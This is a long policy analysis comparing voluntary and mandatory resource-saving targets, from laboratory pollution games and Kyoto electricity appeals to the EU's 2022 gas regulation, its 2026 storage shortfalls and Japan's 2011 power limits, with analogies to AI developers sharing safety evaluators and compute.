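Sometimes a regulator can measure only a group's total pollution. It can test the water in a lake for fertiliser, but can't easily tell which farm the fertiliser came from, so any penalty for missing a target has to fall on all the farms or on some of them at random. Economists have tested such penalties in the laboratory, with players acting as polluting firms.

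Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013), in *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, made the most direct comparison between group and individual penalties. They had 160 students play firms under a tax that rose after each round in which total emissions were above a standard and fell after each round in which they were below it. Some firms paid this kind of tax on their own emissions, and others paid it on the whole group's emissions. In the later rounds, total emissions matched the standard on average under both taxes.

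The group tax can work this well because it gives each firm the same immediate reason to cut emissions as the individual tax does. Suppose six firms each emit 10 units and the tax is 2 per unit. Each firm pays 20 under the individual tax and 120 under the group tax, but emitting one more unit adds 2 to its bill in either case. The much higher bills would make the group tax hard to defend politically. Vossler and colleagues also tested a tax already in force, so their result doesn't show that the threat of one would have been enough.

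A fixed fine for missing a target gives weaker incentives, as with the collective trigger for the six developers. Alpizar Rodriguez, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, compared a fine on everyone with a fine on firms picked at random, using Costa Rican students and managers of coffee mills. The two fines performed equally well, leading to the efficient outcome in most cases, though less often than theory predicted. In *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy*, neither fine brought players to the efficient outcome, and those who had played before cut their pollution even less. A tax above the target combined with a subsidy below it worked better, though players had a slight tendency to cut too much.

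Neither kind of fine singles out the firm at fault, so these two studies don't show how group fines compare with individual ones. They do suggest that a pool whose operator knows only the total use should charge members according to the size of the overrun, rather than impose one large penalty once use passes a fixed limit.

*An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment closer to a voluntary target with a fallback. Firms can first meet a pollution target voluntarily. If they miss it, every firm pays a group tax for a set number of rounds before they get another chance. The tax starts at a pollution level below the target, so firms that fail pay something even if they then cut pollution to the target.

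The threat of a harsh enough tax makes it worthwhile for the firms to meet the target together but, as in Dawson and Segerson's model, an outcome where no firm cuts can also be stable. Suter and colleagues proposed to remove this second outcome by tying the later tax to how badly the group had missed the target. Every unit a firm cuts then lowers the tax, even if the group still misses the target. An earlier proposal would have taxed the firms retroactively for the voluntary period, which also works in theory but loses much of the political appeal of asking for voluntary cuts first.

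The published version, *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010), found that the severity of the threatened tax and the chance to communicate were critical to the outcome, so having a fallback was not enough by itself. This fits the result from Ostrom's game, where fines needed to be combined with discussion, and it is a problem for any pool whose members hear about a threat separately and never meet.

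In 2006 Suter and colleagues knew of no working programme of this kind. The nearest American example they cited was a tax on farmland in the Florida Everglades, where farmers got a tax break if phosphorus in the water fell by more than 25%.

### Appeals and prices in Kyoto

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, too short to show whether people tire of being asked to use less. Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018), in *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, followed households in Kyoto prefecture through the summer of 2012 and the following winter. They wrote to all 40,710 residential electricity customers in one area, and 691 eligible households took part. Each received a smart meter, a display and about $240. The economists randomly assigned 154 households to receive appeals, 384 to pay higher prices at peak times and 153 to a control group.

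The afternoon before a very hot or cold weekday, households in the first two groups received a text message. One group's message was an appeal to use less electricity during a three-hour peak the next day. The other group's message announced a price of 65, 85 or 105 cents per kilowatt-hour for the same hours, compared with the usual 25 or so. The table shows how much less electricity each group used in those hours than the control group did.

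| Period | Appeal | Higher price |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 summer days | 3% | 15% |
| First three summer days | 8% | 17% |
| Last three summer days | About 0% | 12% |
| All 21 winter days | 3% | 16% |
| First three winter days | 8% | 17% |
| Last three winter days | 1% | 15% |

The appeal worked at first, but after three days the economists could no longer distinguish its effect from zero. The effect returned in full after a break of about three months, then faded again. The response to higher prices was much steadier, though it weakened at the end of the summer. This was perhaps because those days fell in September, when Japanese households use less air conditioning and have less to switch off.

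Unlike the appeal group, the price group also used less electricity in the hours just before and after the peak, and it kept saving in the months after the higher prices ended. In a follow-up survey, the price group reported more economical habits with air conditioners, computers and other appliances. The economists found no evidence that purchases of efficient equipment explained the savings.

Larger price increases cut use only slightly more than the smallest one. In summer, the smallest increase, to 65 cents, cut use by 14%, and an increase to 105 cents cut it by 16.6%.

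These figures suggest that an operator could reasonably rely on an appeal if it runs short for a few days once or twice a year, but would soon get very little restraint if it asked every week. However, Ito and colleagues tested a weak form of voluntary restraint. The households had no numerical target, made no promise, and didn't learn what their neighbours were saving. Japan's national power-saving campaign was also already under way, so the experiment measured the effect of one more appeal. The higher prices were not a mandatory limit, since a household could use as much as it was willing to pay for.

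### What long-lived commons have in common

Experiments can't show what keeps an arrangement going for decades. For that, Ostrom compared shared resources that had lasted with others that had failed. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* she drew up eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share:

- The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group entitled to use it.
- The rules fit local conditions, and what members take is in proportion to what they put in.
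- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors check the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious breaches.
- Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments recognise the members' right to organise.
- In large systems, small groups handle local matters within larger bodies.

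Two of Ostrom's principles concern monitoring and penalties, so the principles don't amount to a case for voluntary restraint. The commons she studied differ from ordinary regulation in that the users help make and enforce the rules. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom cited large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world as evidence against the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than users do.

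Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies that had explicitly or implicitly evaluated the design principles. Their paper, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, found the principles well supported overall. It also split three of them in two, because a commons may satisfy only one half of a principle. For example, a fishing village may know who is allowed to fish but not where the fish stock begins and ends. Its rules may suit the local waters but divide the costs unfairly, and its monitors may track the boats but not the fish stock.

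Reviews like this have limits that more cases wouldn't fix. Researchers write more often about commons that survived than about those that failed early. Many also knew Ostrom's list before they began, and may have looked harder for what was on it. Cases coded as "monitoring present" can have anything from a weekly glance to a full-time guard. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since people who already trust each other find it easier to agree on monitors and mild penalties.

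Even so, the principles help identify features that AI pools lack. In the British computing call, a late review leads straight to rejection, with no lighter penalty first. The organisations that share METR's time have no common body to set rules for its use or settle disputes about who goes first.

### Language models in the same games

Researchers have also replaced the human players with language models. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the models take their catch and discuss it, and then the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Each model can therefore take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50, which is too little to repeat the 75-tonne catch.

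All but the strongest models of the time exhausted the resource, and the best one sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was critical, as it is with people. The models also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Many of the failures seem to have come from poor foresight more than greed, because the weaker models couldn't predict how their catch would affect the lake later.

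Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. They confirmed that large models could sustain the resource with or without the extra prompt, while small ones failed without it. But more capable models do not always cooperate more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models in a contribution game where they could choose to join a group with penalties. OpenAI's o1 series, which works through problems at length before answering, cooperated less than some ordinary models did.

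Both results could be right, because the games differ. Foresight helps a fisher see that the lake will empty, but in a contribution game it may only help a player see that they earn more by free riding. These studies used models that are now far behind the best, so their results may not hold for current ones. The models' training data also includes a great deal about overgrazed pastures and Ostrom's work, and a model that recognises the game may give the textbook answer without being disposed to hold back elsewhere. Simulated fishers are also poor evidence about AI companies, where executives and investors decide how much compute and testing to use.

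### From students and households to firms and states

Players in Ostrom's game earned $15 to $25, and those in Fehr and Gächter's about $34, whereas a few extra weeks of testing or computing before a launch could be worth millions to a developer. The laboratory results suggest that higher stakes weaken cooperation. In Ostrom's game, raising the endowment from 10 to 25 tokens cut the return under repeated discussion from 99% to 73% of the maximum. Developers racing to release a model may therefore break promises they would keep if they had less to gain.

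Results also depend on who takes part. Alpizar Rodriguez and colleagues found that coffee-mill managers and students behaved differently in the same game, so even a well-replicated result from students may not apply to people who run businesses. Fehr and Gächter attribute punishment to anger at free riders, but a company's managers may feel that anger and still have to justify the expense of acting on it. The Kyoto households had volunteered for an energy experiment and made up less than 2% of those invited, so if anything they were probably more willing than their neighbours to respond.

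In other ways, AI developers are more like the laboratory groups than households are, because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly. Fehr and Gächter's players contributed more when they stayed in the same group, with or without punishment. But rival companies can't talk as freely as Ostrom's players, because competition law restricts what they may agree on. A discussion about sharing evaluators could easily turn into one about launch dates.

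States can talk more freely than Ostrom's players could, but they have no experimenter to collect fines. A government that wants to punish another for taking too much has to use trade or diplomacy, or overuse the resource itself, and doing so causes it some harm too. Ostrom's players often punished too readily even though they had to pay to do it, but a government has to explain the harm to its voters and may well prefer to let the breach pass.

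## The European Union's gas target and its unused fallback

In July 2022 the 27 governments of the European Union (EU) set a voluntary target for each member state to use 15% less natural gas for eight months. A further decision could make the cut mandatory. Russia had supplied 45% of the EU's gas in 2021, but after it invaded Ukraine its deliveries fell to less than 30% of their usual level. Pipelines connect most member states, and all member states buy liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship, on the same world market. Gas that one country saves is therefore available to the others.

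### The target and its baseline

Ministers agreed the rules on 26 July, six days after the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its plan. The agreed text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on coordinated demand reduction measures for gas* (2022), became Council Regulation 2022/1369 in August. Article 3 required governments to use their "best efforts" to cut gas consumption by at least 15% between 1 August 2022 and 31 March 2023. The baseline was each country's average consumption in the same months of the previous five years.

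Governments couldn't raise this baseline by burning more gas before the target period began, because nearly all of the five years were already over. Averaging five winters also evened out unusually cold or warm ones. Gas put into storage did not count as consumption, so a country could fill its reserves without appearing to miss the target.

Every member state had the same percentage target, however much Russian gas it used. Governments could choose their own methods, but they had to consider cutting gas use in power stations, helping industry switch fuels, running public campaigns and limiting heating and cooling. They were to spare households and essential services where possible. Governments burn little gas themselves, so to meet the target they had to change the behaviour of millions of people and firms.

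### Who could make the cut compulsory

Under Article 4, the fallback took effect if the Council, where the national governments vote, declared a "Union alert". It could do so only on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission had to propose an alert if it saw a substantial risk of a severe shortage, or exceptionally high demand, that the voluntary cuts could not deal with. It also had to propose one if at least five countries that had declared a national alert asked it to.

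The final decision needed a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission had originally wanted to declare the alert itself, but the governments kept that power. The governments that the rule would bind therefore decided whether it took effect, as if the six developers in the earlier example could vote on whether to penalize themselves.

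The Council never declared an alert, and the cut remained voluntary throughout.

The trigger was collective, but its effects would have varied by country. Article 5 set the mandatory cut at 15%, the same as the voluntary one, and gave countries credit for what they had already saved. A country that had met the target would not have had to cut further, whereas the collective penalty for the six developers also fell on those that had shown restraint. Because of the credit, governments also had no reason to delay easy savings in case they needed them later.

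The fallback was a threat mainly to countries that delayed saving gas. Suppose a country uses twice as much gas per month from October to March as it does in August and September. If it has saved nothing when the Council declares an alert on 1 January, it would have to make the whole eight months' saving in the last three, by cutting its use by 35% in each.

### Exemptions that made the rule softer than the target

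Several exemptions applied only to the mandatory cut:

- A country with no direct gas connection to another member state was exempt. This covered Ireland, whose pipelines run to Great Britain, as well as Malta and Cyprus.
- A country whose electricity grid ran in step only with that of a non-EU country was exempt if it lost that link and needed gas to keep its grid stable. This was for the Baltic states, which were still on the Russian system.
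- A country with limited capacity to export gas to its neighbours could reduce the cut by 8 percentage points, to 7%, if it was already using that capacity almost fully.
- A country could leave out gas that its industry used as a raw material, as fertiliser plants do, and credit itself for storage that was ahead of schedule.
- A country facing an electricity crisis could temporarily cut less.

For example, a country with a baseline of 20 billion cubic metres (bcm) would have to save 3 bcm to meet the voluntary target. If its industry used 2 bcm as a raw material and its storage was 1 bcm ahead of schedule, the mandatory cut would apply to only 17 bcm and come to 2.55 bcm. If the country also qualified for the 8-point reduction, the cut would fall to about 1.2 bcm.

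The mandatory target also allowed a higher baseline. If a country's consumption in the winter of 2021–22 was at least 8% above its five-year average, its cut would be measured from that winter's consumption instead of the average. A country that averaged 10 bcm but used 11 bcm that winter would have been limited to 8.5 bcm under the voluntary target and 9.35 bcm under the mandatory one.

These concessions probably helped governments agree on the regulation in six days, but they weakened the threat of mandatory cuts. A government with a large exemption could expect mandatory cuts to be less of a burden than the voluntary target. By Segerson and Miceli's reasoning, such a government had no reason to reach 15% just to avoid an alert.

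Enforcement was also mild. Under Article 8, each country monitored its own savings and reported them to the Commission every two months. If a country seemed likely to miss a mandatory cut, the Commission would ask it for a plan and comment on the plan, and the country would have to take "due account" of the comments. The regulation set no fine for missing the cut. The Commission can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law, but such cases usually take years, and this cut was to last eight months.

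A country also faced more immediate pressure if it asked its neighbours for emergency gas under existing solidarity rules. The Commission would then ask it for a plan to save more gas at home, whether or not the Council had declared an alert. This request would come when the country most needed its neighbours' goodwill.

### Who met the target

The EU as a whole cut its gas use by 19.2% in the first six months, according to the European Commission's *Review on the functioning of Regulation (EU) 2022/1369* (2023). This saved about 41.5 bcm, over 90% of what the target required by the end of March. The cuts varied very widely between member states.

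| Country | Change in gas use, August 2022 to January 2023, from the five-year average |
|---|---|
| Finland | −58.5% |
| Lithuania | −40.5% |
| Sweden | −40.2% |
| Netherlands | −29.5% |
| Germany | −19.4% |
| Italy | −18.6% |
| France | −17.1% |
| Poland | −14.9% |
| Slovenia | −14.2% |
| Spain | −13.7% |
| Ireland | −0.3% |
| Slovakia | +4.6% |
| Malta | +12.1% |

Of the 26 member states that use natural gas (all but Cyprus), 20 reached the 15% target and six missed it. Poland, Slovenia and Spain came close. Ireland and Malta fell far short, but the mandatory rule would not have applied to them. Only Slovakia missed by a wide margin without an obvious exemption, and the Commission marked its figure with a caveat.

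Spain's 13.7% cut missed the voluntary target. Its pipelines to the rest of Europe are small, so it may have qualified for the 8-point reduction, in which case its cut was almost twice what the fallback would have required.

In March 2023 the Council extended the regulation for a year. Gas use between August 2022 and December 2023 was 18% below the baseline, a saving of about 101 bcm, according to the European Commission's *Review on the functioning of Regulation (EU) 2022/1369* (2024). Over those 17 months, 21 of the 26 countries cut their use by at least 15%.

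### Weather, prices and policy

Europe's mild winter and record gas prices could each have reduced gas consumption without any regulation.

Between August and December 2022, the EU used 30 bcm less gas than the baseline, and the European Commission attributed about 5 bcm of this to mild temperatures. The other 25 bcm is about 15% of the baseline for those months, so the EU would only just have met its target in normal weather.

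The cuts also varied widely from month to month. The EU's cut was 25% in November, 12.4% in December and 22.2% in January. Germany's fell from 28.3% in November to 4.7% in December. The target was the same in all three months, so temperature probably caused most of the variation.

Over the whole winter, the need for heating was 7% below the five-year average, while gas use was down 19%. In the first two months of the next winter, the figures were 9% and 22%. The European Commission concluded that people and firms had saved considerably more than the weather explained, partly because of government measures.

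The timing of the savings suggests that the regulation deserves little of the credit. Ruhnau, Stiewe and colleagues (2023), in *Natural gas savings in Germany during the 2022 energy crisis*, estimated that Germany used 23% less gas in the second half of 2022 than would be expected from the temperature, the season and earlier trends. But industry had begun to cut back in September 2021, nearly a year before the regulation, when prices were already rising. Households and small businesses began to save substantially in March 2022, just after the invasion. The regulation can't have caused either change, though it may have helped to sustain both.

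Price is the most likely explanation for industry's lower gas use. Energy-intensive production fell during the crisis, and gas use fell with it. By the end of 2023 the EU had saved more than 15% overall, so industry could have used more gas without putting the target at risk, but it did not. The European Commission suspected a more lasting decline in the production of chemicals, metals, paper and minerals. It also expected factories that had switched to other fuels to return to gas once it was cheaper, which is consistent with firms responding to prices. When a factory closes because it can't afford gas, the pool gains as much gas as it would from restraint, but the people who worked there are hurt much more.

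Household savings are harder to explain. Households contributed about 43% of the total savings and industry about 47%, according to estimates for nine countries. Households faced higher bills, news of the war and public campaigns at the same time, though many paid the higher prices only when their contracts changed. These influences are hard to separate because almost everyone was subject to all of them.

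The savings lasted, however. Together, the two reviews imply that gas use was still about 17% below the baseline between February and December 2023. By March 2023 the wholesale price had fallen from a peak of over €320 per megawatt-hour to less than €45, though this was still twice the historic norm. The lasting savings look more like the Kyoto households' steady response to higher prices than their short-lived response to appeals. But closed factories, better insulation and a second mild start to winter would also have kept gas use down.

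Power stations contributed the least to the savings because many French nuclear plants were out of service in 2022 and a drought had reduced hydropower. A gas target could not replace that lost electricity. Gas use for electricity fell by only about 2% in the first six months, then fell further in 2023 as nuclear and hydropower recovered and new wind and solar capacity came into use.

The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending and how the EU applies its policies, accepted in *Security of the supply of gas in the EU* (2024) that the EU had met the target. It could not establish whether the reduction was due to EU action or to high prices and a warm winter.

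### How much the threat contributed

The fallback seems to have had little effect. Half of the 26 countries cut their gas use by more than 20% in the first six months, whereas many would have stopped near 15% if governments had been saving mainly to avoid an alert. The largest cuts were in Finland, Sweden and the Baltic states, where many users could burn other fuels or had lost their Russian supply, rather than in countries that had more to fear from an alert.

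Ireland and Malta, the two gas users that were exempt, saved less than all the others except Slovakia. This fits the view that the threat mattered, but the two countries can't serve as a control group because they were also unusual in other ways. Neither was connected to the continental pipeline network, and both relied heavily on gas for electricity, the use in which the EU as a whole found it hardest to save.

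The voluntary target probably contributed somewhat more to the savings than the threat of making it mandatory. It gave governments a common number, required them to revise their emergency plans and made their results comparable. Most governments ran information campaigns and limited heating in public buildings, and several also restricted lighting. Some would have done this anyway. Prices and the war probably caused most of the savings, with the target helping governments organise the rest. There isn't enough evidence to estimate the share due to each.

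Better monitoring would have helped answer the question. EU statistics break down gas use by sector only once a year, with a year's delay. The European Commission acknowledged in 2023 that it did not fully understand who was saving gas, and that this made it harder to design cheaper measures. A year later it was still relying on estimates from nine countries.

Prices also limit how far the gas case applies to safety testing. A gas shortage raises the price for almost everyone, so people use less even if they don't know about a target. Evaluators' time has no market price, so a developer that wants more of METR's time during a shortage doesn't pay a higher rate. A 15% target for evaluator-days would have to work without rising prices, which probably did the most to reduce gas use. A computing cluster could come closer to the gas case if its operator charged more when the machines were full.

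### Electricity, with a compulsory cut at the peak

In October 2022 the Council adopted another emergency law, Regulation 2022/1854, which combined voluntary and mandatory cuts in electricity use from the start. The Council asked governments to try to reduce total consumption by 10% each month from November 2022 to March 2023, compared with the same months in the previous five years. It required them to cut consumption in peak hours by an average of 5% from December to March. Each government chose its peak hours, which had to make up at least 10% of all hours in the period.

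The Council's mandatory cut was much smaller than its voluntary one. It covered 10% of the hours in those four months, which is about 290 hours, or less than two and a half a day. A 5% cut in those hours saves slightly more than 0.5% of the electricity used over the period, because consumption is somewhat higher at the peak. But the grid is most likely to run short during peak hours, and operators often turn to gas-fired power stations then, so a small saving at the peak is worth more than the same saving at night.

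Electricity savings seem to have fallen short of the law's voluntary target. The European Commission reported that electricity demand fell by 6% in 2023, although the law covered only the first three months of that year. Gas savings were much larger, at 18%, and the voluntary target for gas was also higher.

The peak-hour electricity cut is harder to judge than the gas cut because governments measured the 5% against grid operators' forecasts of how much electricity people would use without the new measures. If a forecast was 3% too high, a country could report a 5% cut after a real saving of about 2%. Anyone with the consumption statistics could check the percentage for gas.

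The same division could suit a computing cluster, where the hours before a conference deadline are much busier than the rest of the year. An operator could require cuts in those hours and only ask for restraint at other times. It would have better data than the European governments did, because it can see which jobs are queued.

### Appeals without a fallback in 2026

The gas regulation expired at the end of March 2024. The Council replaced it with a recommendation to keep saving 15%, which has no legal force and no provision for an alert. Two years later Europe was short of gas again and had no fallback if voluntary savings were too small.

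The cause was the war that followed the US-Israeli attack on Iran. In March 2026 the war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route tankers take from the Persian Gulf. In a communication published by the Council of the European Union in April, the Commission saw no immediate threat to supplies but put the extra spending on imported fossil fuels at €24 billion so far. By December its vice-president, Teresa Ribera, put the cost of the crisis to Europe in 2026 at more than €150 billion, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas propone eliminar la obligación de llenar al 90 % las reservas* (2026).

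In response, the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, wrote to governments in March to ask for voluntary savings, and in May the Commission published a catalogue of ways to use less oil and gas. The Commission estimated that implementing existing EU energy rules faster could save 10 to 15 bcm of gas a year (The Brussels Times, *EU catalogue reveals urgent steps to slash gas and oil demand*, 2026). Savings in 2022 and 2023 averaged about 71 bcm a year.

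Jørgensen wrote again in September, and Euronews reported his request in *EU tells EU countries to cut gas demand amid rising supply concerns* (2026). When energy ministers met on 29 October, they had no alert to vote on. They could have adopted a new emergency regulation, as they had within days in 2022, so governments could not entirely rule out a compulsory cut. But the regulation was only a possibility, with no agreed percentage, baseline or trigger.

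It is too early to say how much gas these appeals saved. Prices rose again, as in 2022, so any estimate will have to separate the effect of the appeals from that of higher prices. In November 2026 the main European gas price passed €90 per megawatt-hour, about twice its March 2023 level but far below the 2022 peak.

### A binding storage target that governments missed

Since 2022, the EU has required each country to fill its gas storage before winter, originally to 90% of capacity. Companies contribute to the pool by buying gas in the summer and storing it underground. This stored gas provides around a third of the EU's winter supply. Countries met the target easily at first, and the EU's storage was 99% full on 1 November 2023.

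In 2025 the EU extended the rule to the end of 2027 and relaxed it. Countries can now reach 90% at any time between 1 October and 1 December, with further allowances for difficult markets or technical problems, according to Debrecen Sun's *Commission welcomes political agreement on gas storage extension* (2025). In a difficult market, a country can fall short by up to 10 percentage points. The Commission can allow up to 5 more, which would bring the requirement as low as 75%, and it said it was ready to do so in a leaked draft of its *EU Energy Action Plan* (2026). Countries with very large storage relative to their own needs also have a lower target.

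EU gas storage was just over 72% full in early October 2026, the lowest level for the time of year since records began in 2011, according to Antena 3's *Bruxelles-ul schimbă regulile privind rezervele de gaze*. It fell to about 70% by 20 November and 64.5% by the end of the month, compared with a five-year average of almost 84%. The EU average can't show which countries broke the rule, because their targets differ.

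Rhein-Zeitung's *Energiesicherheit* reported that Germany's storage was about 59% full at the beginning of November and 51% a few weeks later. Both figures are well below 75%, so Germany did not comply unless it also had technical grounds for a lower target. Germany has more than a fifth of the EU's storage capacity, so its shortfall explains a good part of the low average.

The target was missed because storing gas offered little profit in 2026. Storage companies normally buy gas when it is cheap in summer and sell it at a profit in winter, but the war kept summer prices high. Germany and the Netherlands had relied largely on companies to store gas, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere noi puteri în criza gazelor*. The Netherlands eventually spent over €1 billion to refill its storage. German officials blamed the targets themselves for the slow refilling, and also pointed to neighbours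 that had subsidised purchases earlier.

Critics of the targets argue in Dir.bg's *ЕС отменя задължителните резерви от газ* that when the law requires countries to buy a known quantity by a known date, traders can anticipate the purchases and raise the price. The complaint has some merit, and the EU had tried to reduce the problem by widening the deadline to a two-month window. Safety testing could have the same problem. If a law required every developer to obtain outside tests by the same date, the few qualified evaluators could charge more or lower their standards, but they could not do more tests properly.

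The penalty for missing the storage target was also weak. The Commission could issue recommendations and then ask for corrective measures. In November Germany announced that it would let its own storage requirements lapse in March 2027 and create a strategic reserve to cover 30 days without any deliveries. On 2 December, before Germany had changed course, the Commission proposed letting the EU target expire at the end of 2027. Jørgensen denied that German pressure had influenced the decision.

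Legal force is therefore a poor guide to compliance in these two cases. Governments exceeded a voluntary target for cutting gas use when high prices were also pushing consumers to use less, but missed a mandatory target for storing gas when high prices made storage unprofitable. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and a stiffer penalty might have changed the second result. But they suggest asking what a party would gain or lose by complying before asking whether the target is binding.

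Europe can miss the target without running out of gas. The EU's expert advisers considered it adequately prepared for the winter, partly because it now uses less gas and can import more by ship. But Europe's gas network operators had warned in October that a long cold spell could reduce storage to 11% of capacity, and that Germany could empty its reserves.

### The crisis powers proposed in December 2026

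The Commission's proposal of 2 December would replace the EU's main laws on gas supply (2017) and electricity crises (2019). Gas suppliers would have to guarantee deliveries to protected customers, mainly households, essential services and vulnerable small businesses. They could do this with stored gas, import contracts or measures to reduce demand. National governments could add their own storage requirements if they saw risks that the market was not covering.

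The proposal would also give the Commission new powers in a regional or EU-wide emergency. For gas, these include joint purchases, strategic reserves and the temporary return of storage targets. They also include measures to reduce demand, which Antena 3 calls "market mechanisms" and UNN's *The European Commission wants to abandon the gas rules* (2026) describes as incentives to use less. Neither account mentions a percentage cut like the one in 2022.

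One such incentive could be an auction in which factories bid to be paid for using less gas. The 2022 regulation had already encouraged governments to hold these auctions. They make restraint profitable for the factories that can cut their use most cheaply, which fits the evidence that firms respond to prices. But the public pays for them, and a factory that expects an auction has a reason to delay savings it would otherwise have made without payment.

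The proposed powers over electricity are stronger. In September the Commission was already looking for a way to compel reductions (Euronews, *Brussels seeks power to order electricity demand cuts in energy crisis*, 2026). Articles 33 and 34 of the proposal would let it declare an alert or an emergency for a region or the whole EU (A1.ro, *Curentul electric ar putea fi limitat în locuințe în caz de criză*, 2026). Regional centres would plan controlled disconnections of some consumers and divide the cuts fairly among the affected countries. Households would have priority, but in a crisis they might receive only enough electricity for essential needs or, as a last resort, even less.

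This is closer to rationing than to a target with a fallback. Operators can cut off a district within minutes, without anyone's cooperation. After a gas alert in 2022, by contrast, each government would have had to persuade or compel its own consumers to use less over several months.

The proposal would also let the Commission declare the emergency itself. This would be faster than a vote among governments, some of which may hope to avoid the cuts, and would make the threat more believable. The governments refused to give the Commission that power over gas demand in 2022. They and the European Parliament must agree on the new law before any of it can take effect.

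## Voluntary and mandatory cuts compared: Japan, California, Brazil and oil

The EU's fallback of compulsory gas cuts never took effect, so that case provides no evidence of what compulsion would have added. Japan, California and Brazil did compel people to use less electricity or water. In Japan and California, other users, or the same users in other years, were only asked to use less, so compulsory and voluntary cuts can be compared. For oil, an international treaty provides for compulsory cuts, but its members have preferred other methods.

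### One target and two kinds of obligation in Japan

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 put more than 27 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity out of service in eastern Japan. The Tokyo area had rolling blackouts on ten weekdays that month. The Japanese government (2011) expected the east to be 5.85 GW, or 7.3%, short at the summer peak.

The government asked everyone in the areas served by the Tokyo and Tohoku power companies to use 15% less electricity than in the summer of 2010. For customers with contracts of 500 kilowatts (kW) or more, such as factories and large office buildings, the 15% cut was legally required on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m. The fine was up to 1 million yen (about $12,500) for each hour over the limit (Pasquier 2011, *Saving Electricity in a Hurry*). Kimura and Nishio (2013), in a Japanese study also called *Saving Electricity in a Hurry*, add that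 only intentional breaches could be fined.

Each site's peak hourly electricity use had to stay within 85% of its peak the previous summer. Sites or companies could apply to meet a joint limit, so a plant that could cut cheaply could cover for one that couldn't. Waterworks could apply to cut by only 5%, according to the infrastructure ministry (MLIT) in *電気事業法第27条による電力の使用制限の実施*.

In western Japan nobody faced a legal limit. The Kansai region, around Osaka, had a voluntary target of 10%, and the other western regions were asked to save without a numerical target. The table gives the official weather-adjusted estimates of each group's saving, as Kimura and Nishio report them.

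| Group | Tokyo | Tohoku | Kansai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large users | 27% (legal limit) | 18% (legal limit) | 9% (request) |
| Small firms | 19% (request) | 17% (request) | 10% (request) |
| Households | 11% (request) | 18% (request) | 4% (request) |
| All users | 19% | 18% | 8% |

Small firms in both eastern regions beat the 15% target although they faced no penalty. Tokyo's households missed it, and their actual saving at the peak may have been smaller than 11%. TEPCO's *The breakdown of electricity consumption on the date with the peak demand* (2011) compared the busiest hour of 2011 with that of 2010, without adjusting for weather, and put the cuts at 29% for large users, 19% for small firms and 6% for households. The company had hourly records only for most large users. It estimated the rest, and calculated the household figure partly by subtracting everyone else's use from the total.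 Without hourly records for households, a legal hourly limit on them would have been unenforceable.

Higher prices can't explain these savings, as they may explain much of Europe's gas savings, because electricity prices hardly changed in Japan in 2011.

### How much the legal limit added

Large users in Tokyo saved 8 percentage points more than small firms did. Some of that gap could be due to size, since large firms have energy managers and can afford equipment. In Kansai, where both groups were only asked to save, large users saved 1 point less than small firms. If the same difference would have held in the east without the law, the law added about 9 points to large users' savings in Tokyo and 2 in Tohoku.

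Kimura and Nishio's survey of firms after the summer gives some support to the lower figure. Among industrial sites in the two eastern regions, those subject to the legal limit cut their peak demand by 15.7% and smaller ones by 13.2%. In commercial buildings, the figures were 20.1% and 18.1%. The samples are small, at 69 to 254 sites per group, and fewer than a quarter of the firms replied. Still, all the estimates of what the legal limit added are well below what small firms saved on request.

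The request came with a lot of help. Advisers visited about 150,000 businesses in the east, and about 100,000 workplaces in the east and Kansai drew up their own plans, according to JFS's *Outcomes and Lessons Learned from Measures in Japan to Save Electricity* (2012). Power companies published daily forecasts of supply and demand. This was much stronger persuasion than the text messages sent to Kyoto households in the later experiment.

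Fear of blackouts probably mattered as well. Tokyo's small firms saved 9 percentage points more than Kansai's, and its households saved 7 points more, though none of them faced a legal limit. Tokyo had a higher target and had just been through two weeks of power cuts. By this measure, the difference in circumstances had about as large an effect as the largest estimate for the law.

A numerical target without legal force may have added little. In a September 2011 review, Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy estimated how far average weekday peaks had fallen after adjusting for temperature. Kansai, which had a 10% target, cut its peaks by 5.2%. Three western regions without a numerical target cut theirs by more (Chubu by 8.1%, Hokuriku by 6.5% and Kyushu by 5.6%), and two others cut theirs by less. These figures were provisional, and the government later put Kansai's saving at 8%.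 Chubu's result also partly reflects factories changing their working week, since its unadjusted peaks fell by 13.4% on weekdays but only 0.1% on days off.

Okajima, Okajima and Takeuchi (2019), in *Corporate responses to public pressures and price increases*, give a less favourable account of manufacturers. Using monthly records from manufacturing sites, with Chubu as the comparison region, they estimated that electricity use in July and August 2011 was 4.6% lower in Tokyo than it would otherwise have been, and 3.1% lower in Kansai. The 1.5-point difference is no larger than the margin of error on either estimate. Only 32% of the firms cut their use at all, and Okajima and colleagues call the other 68% free riders.

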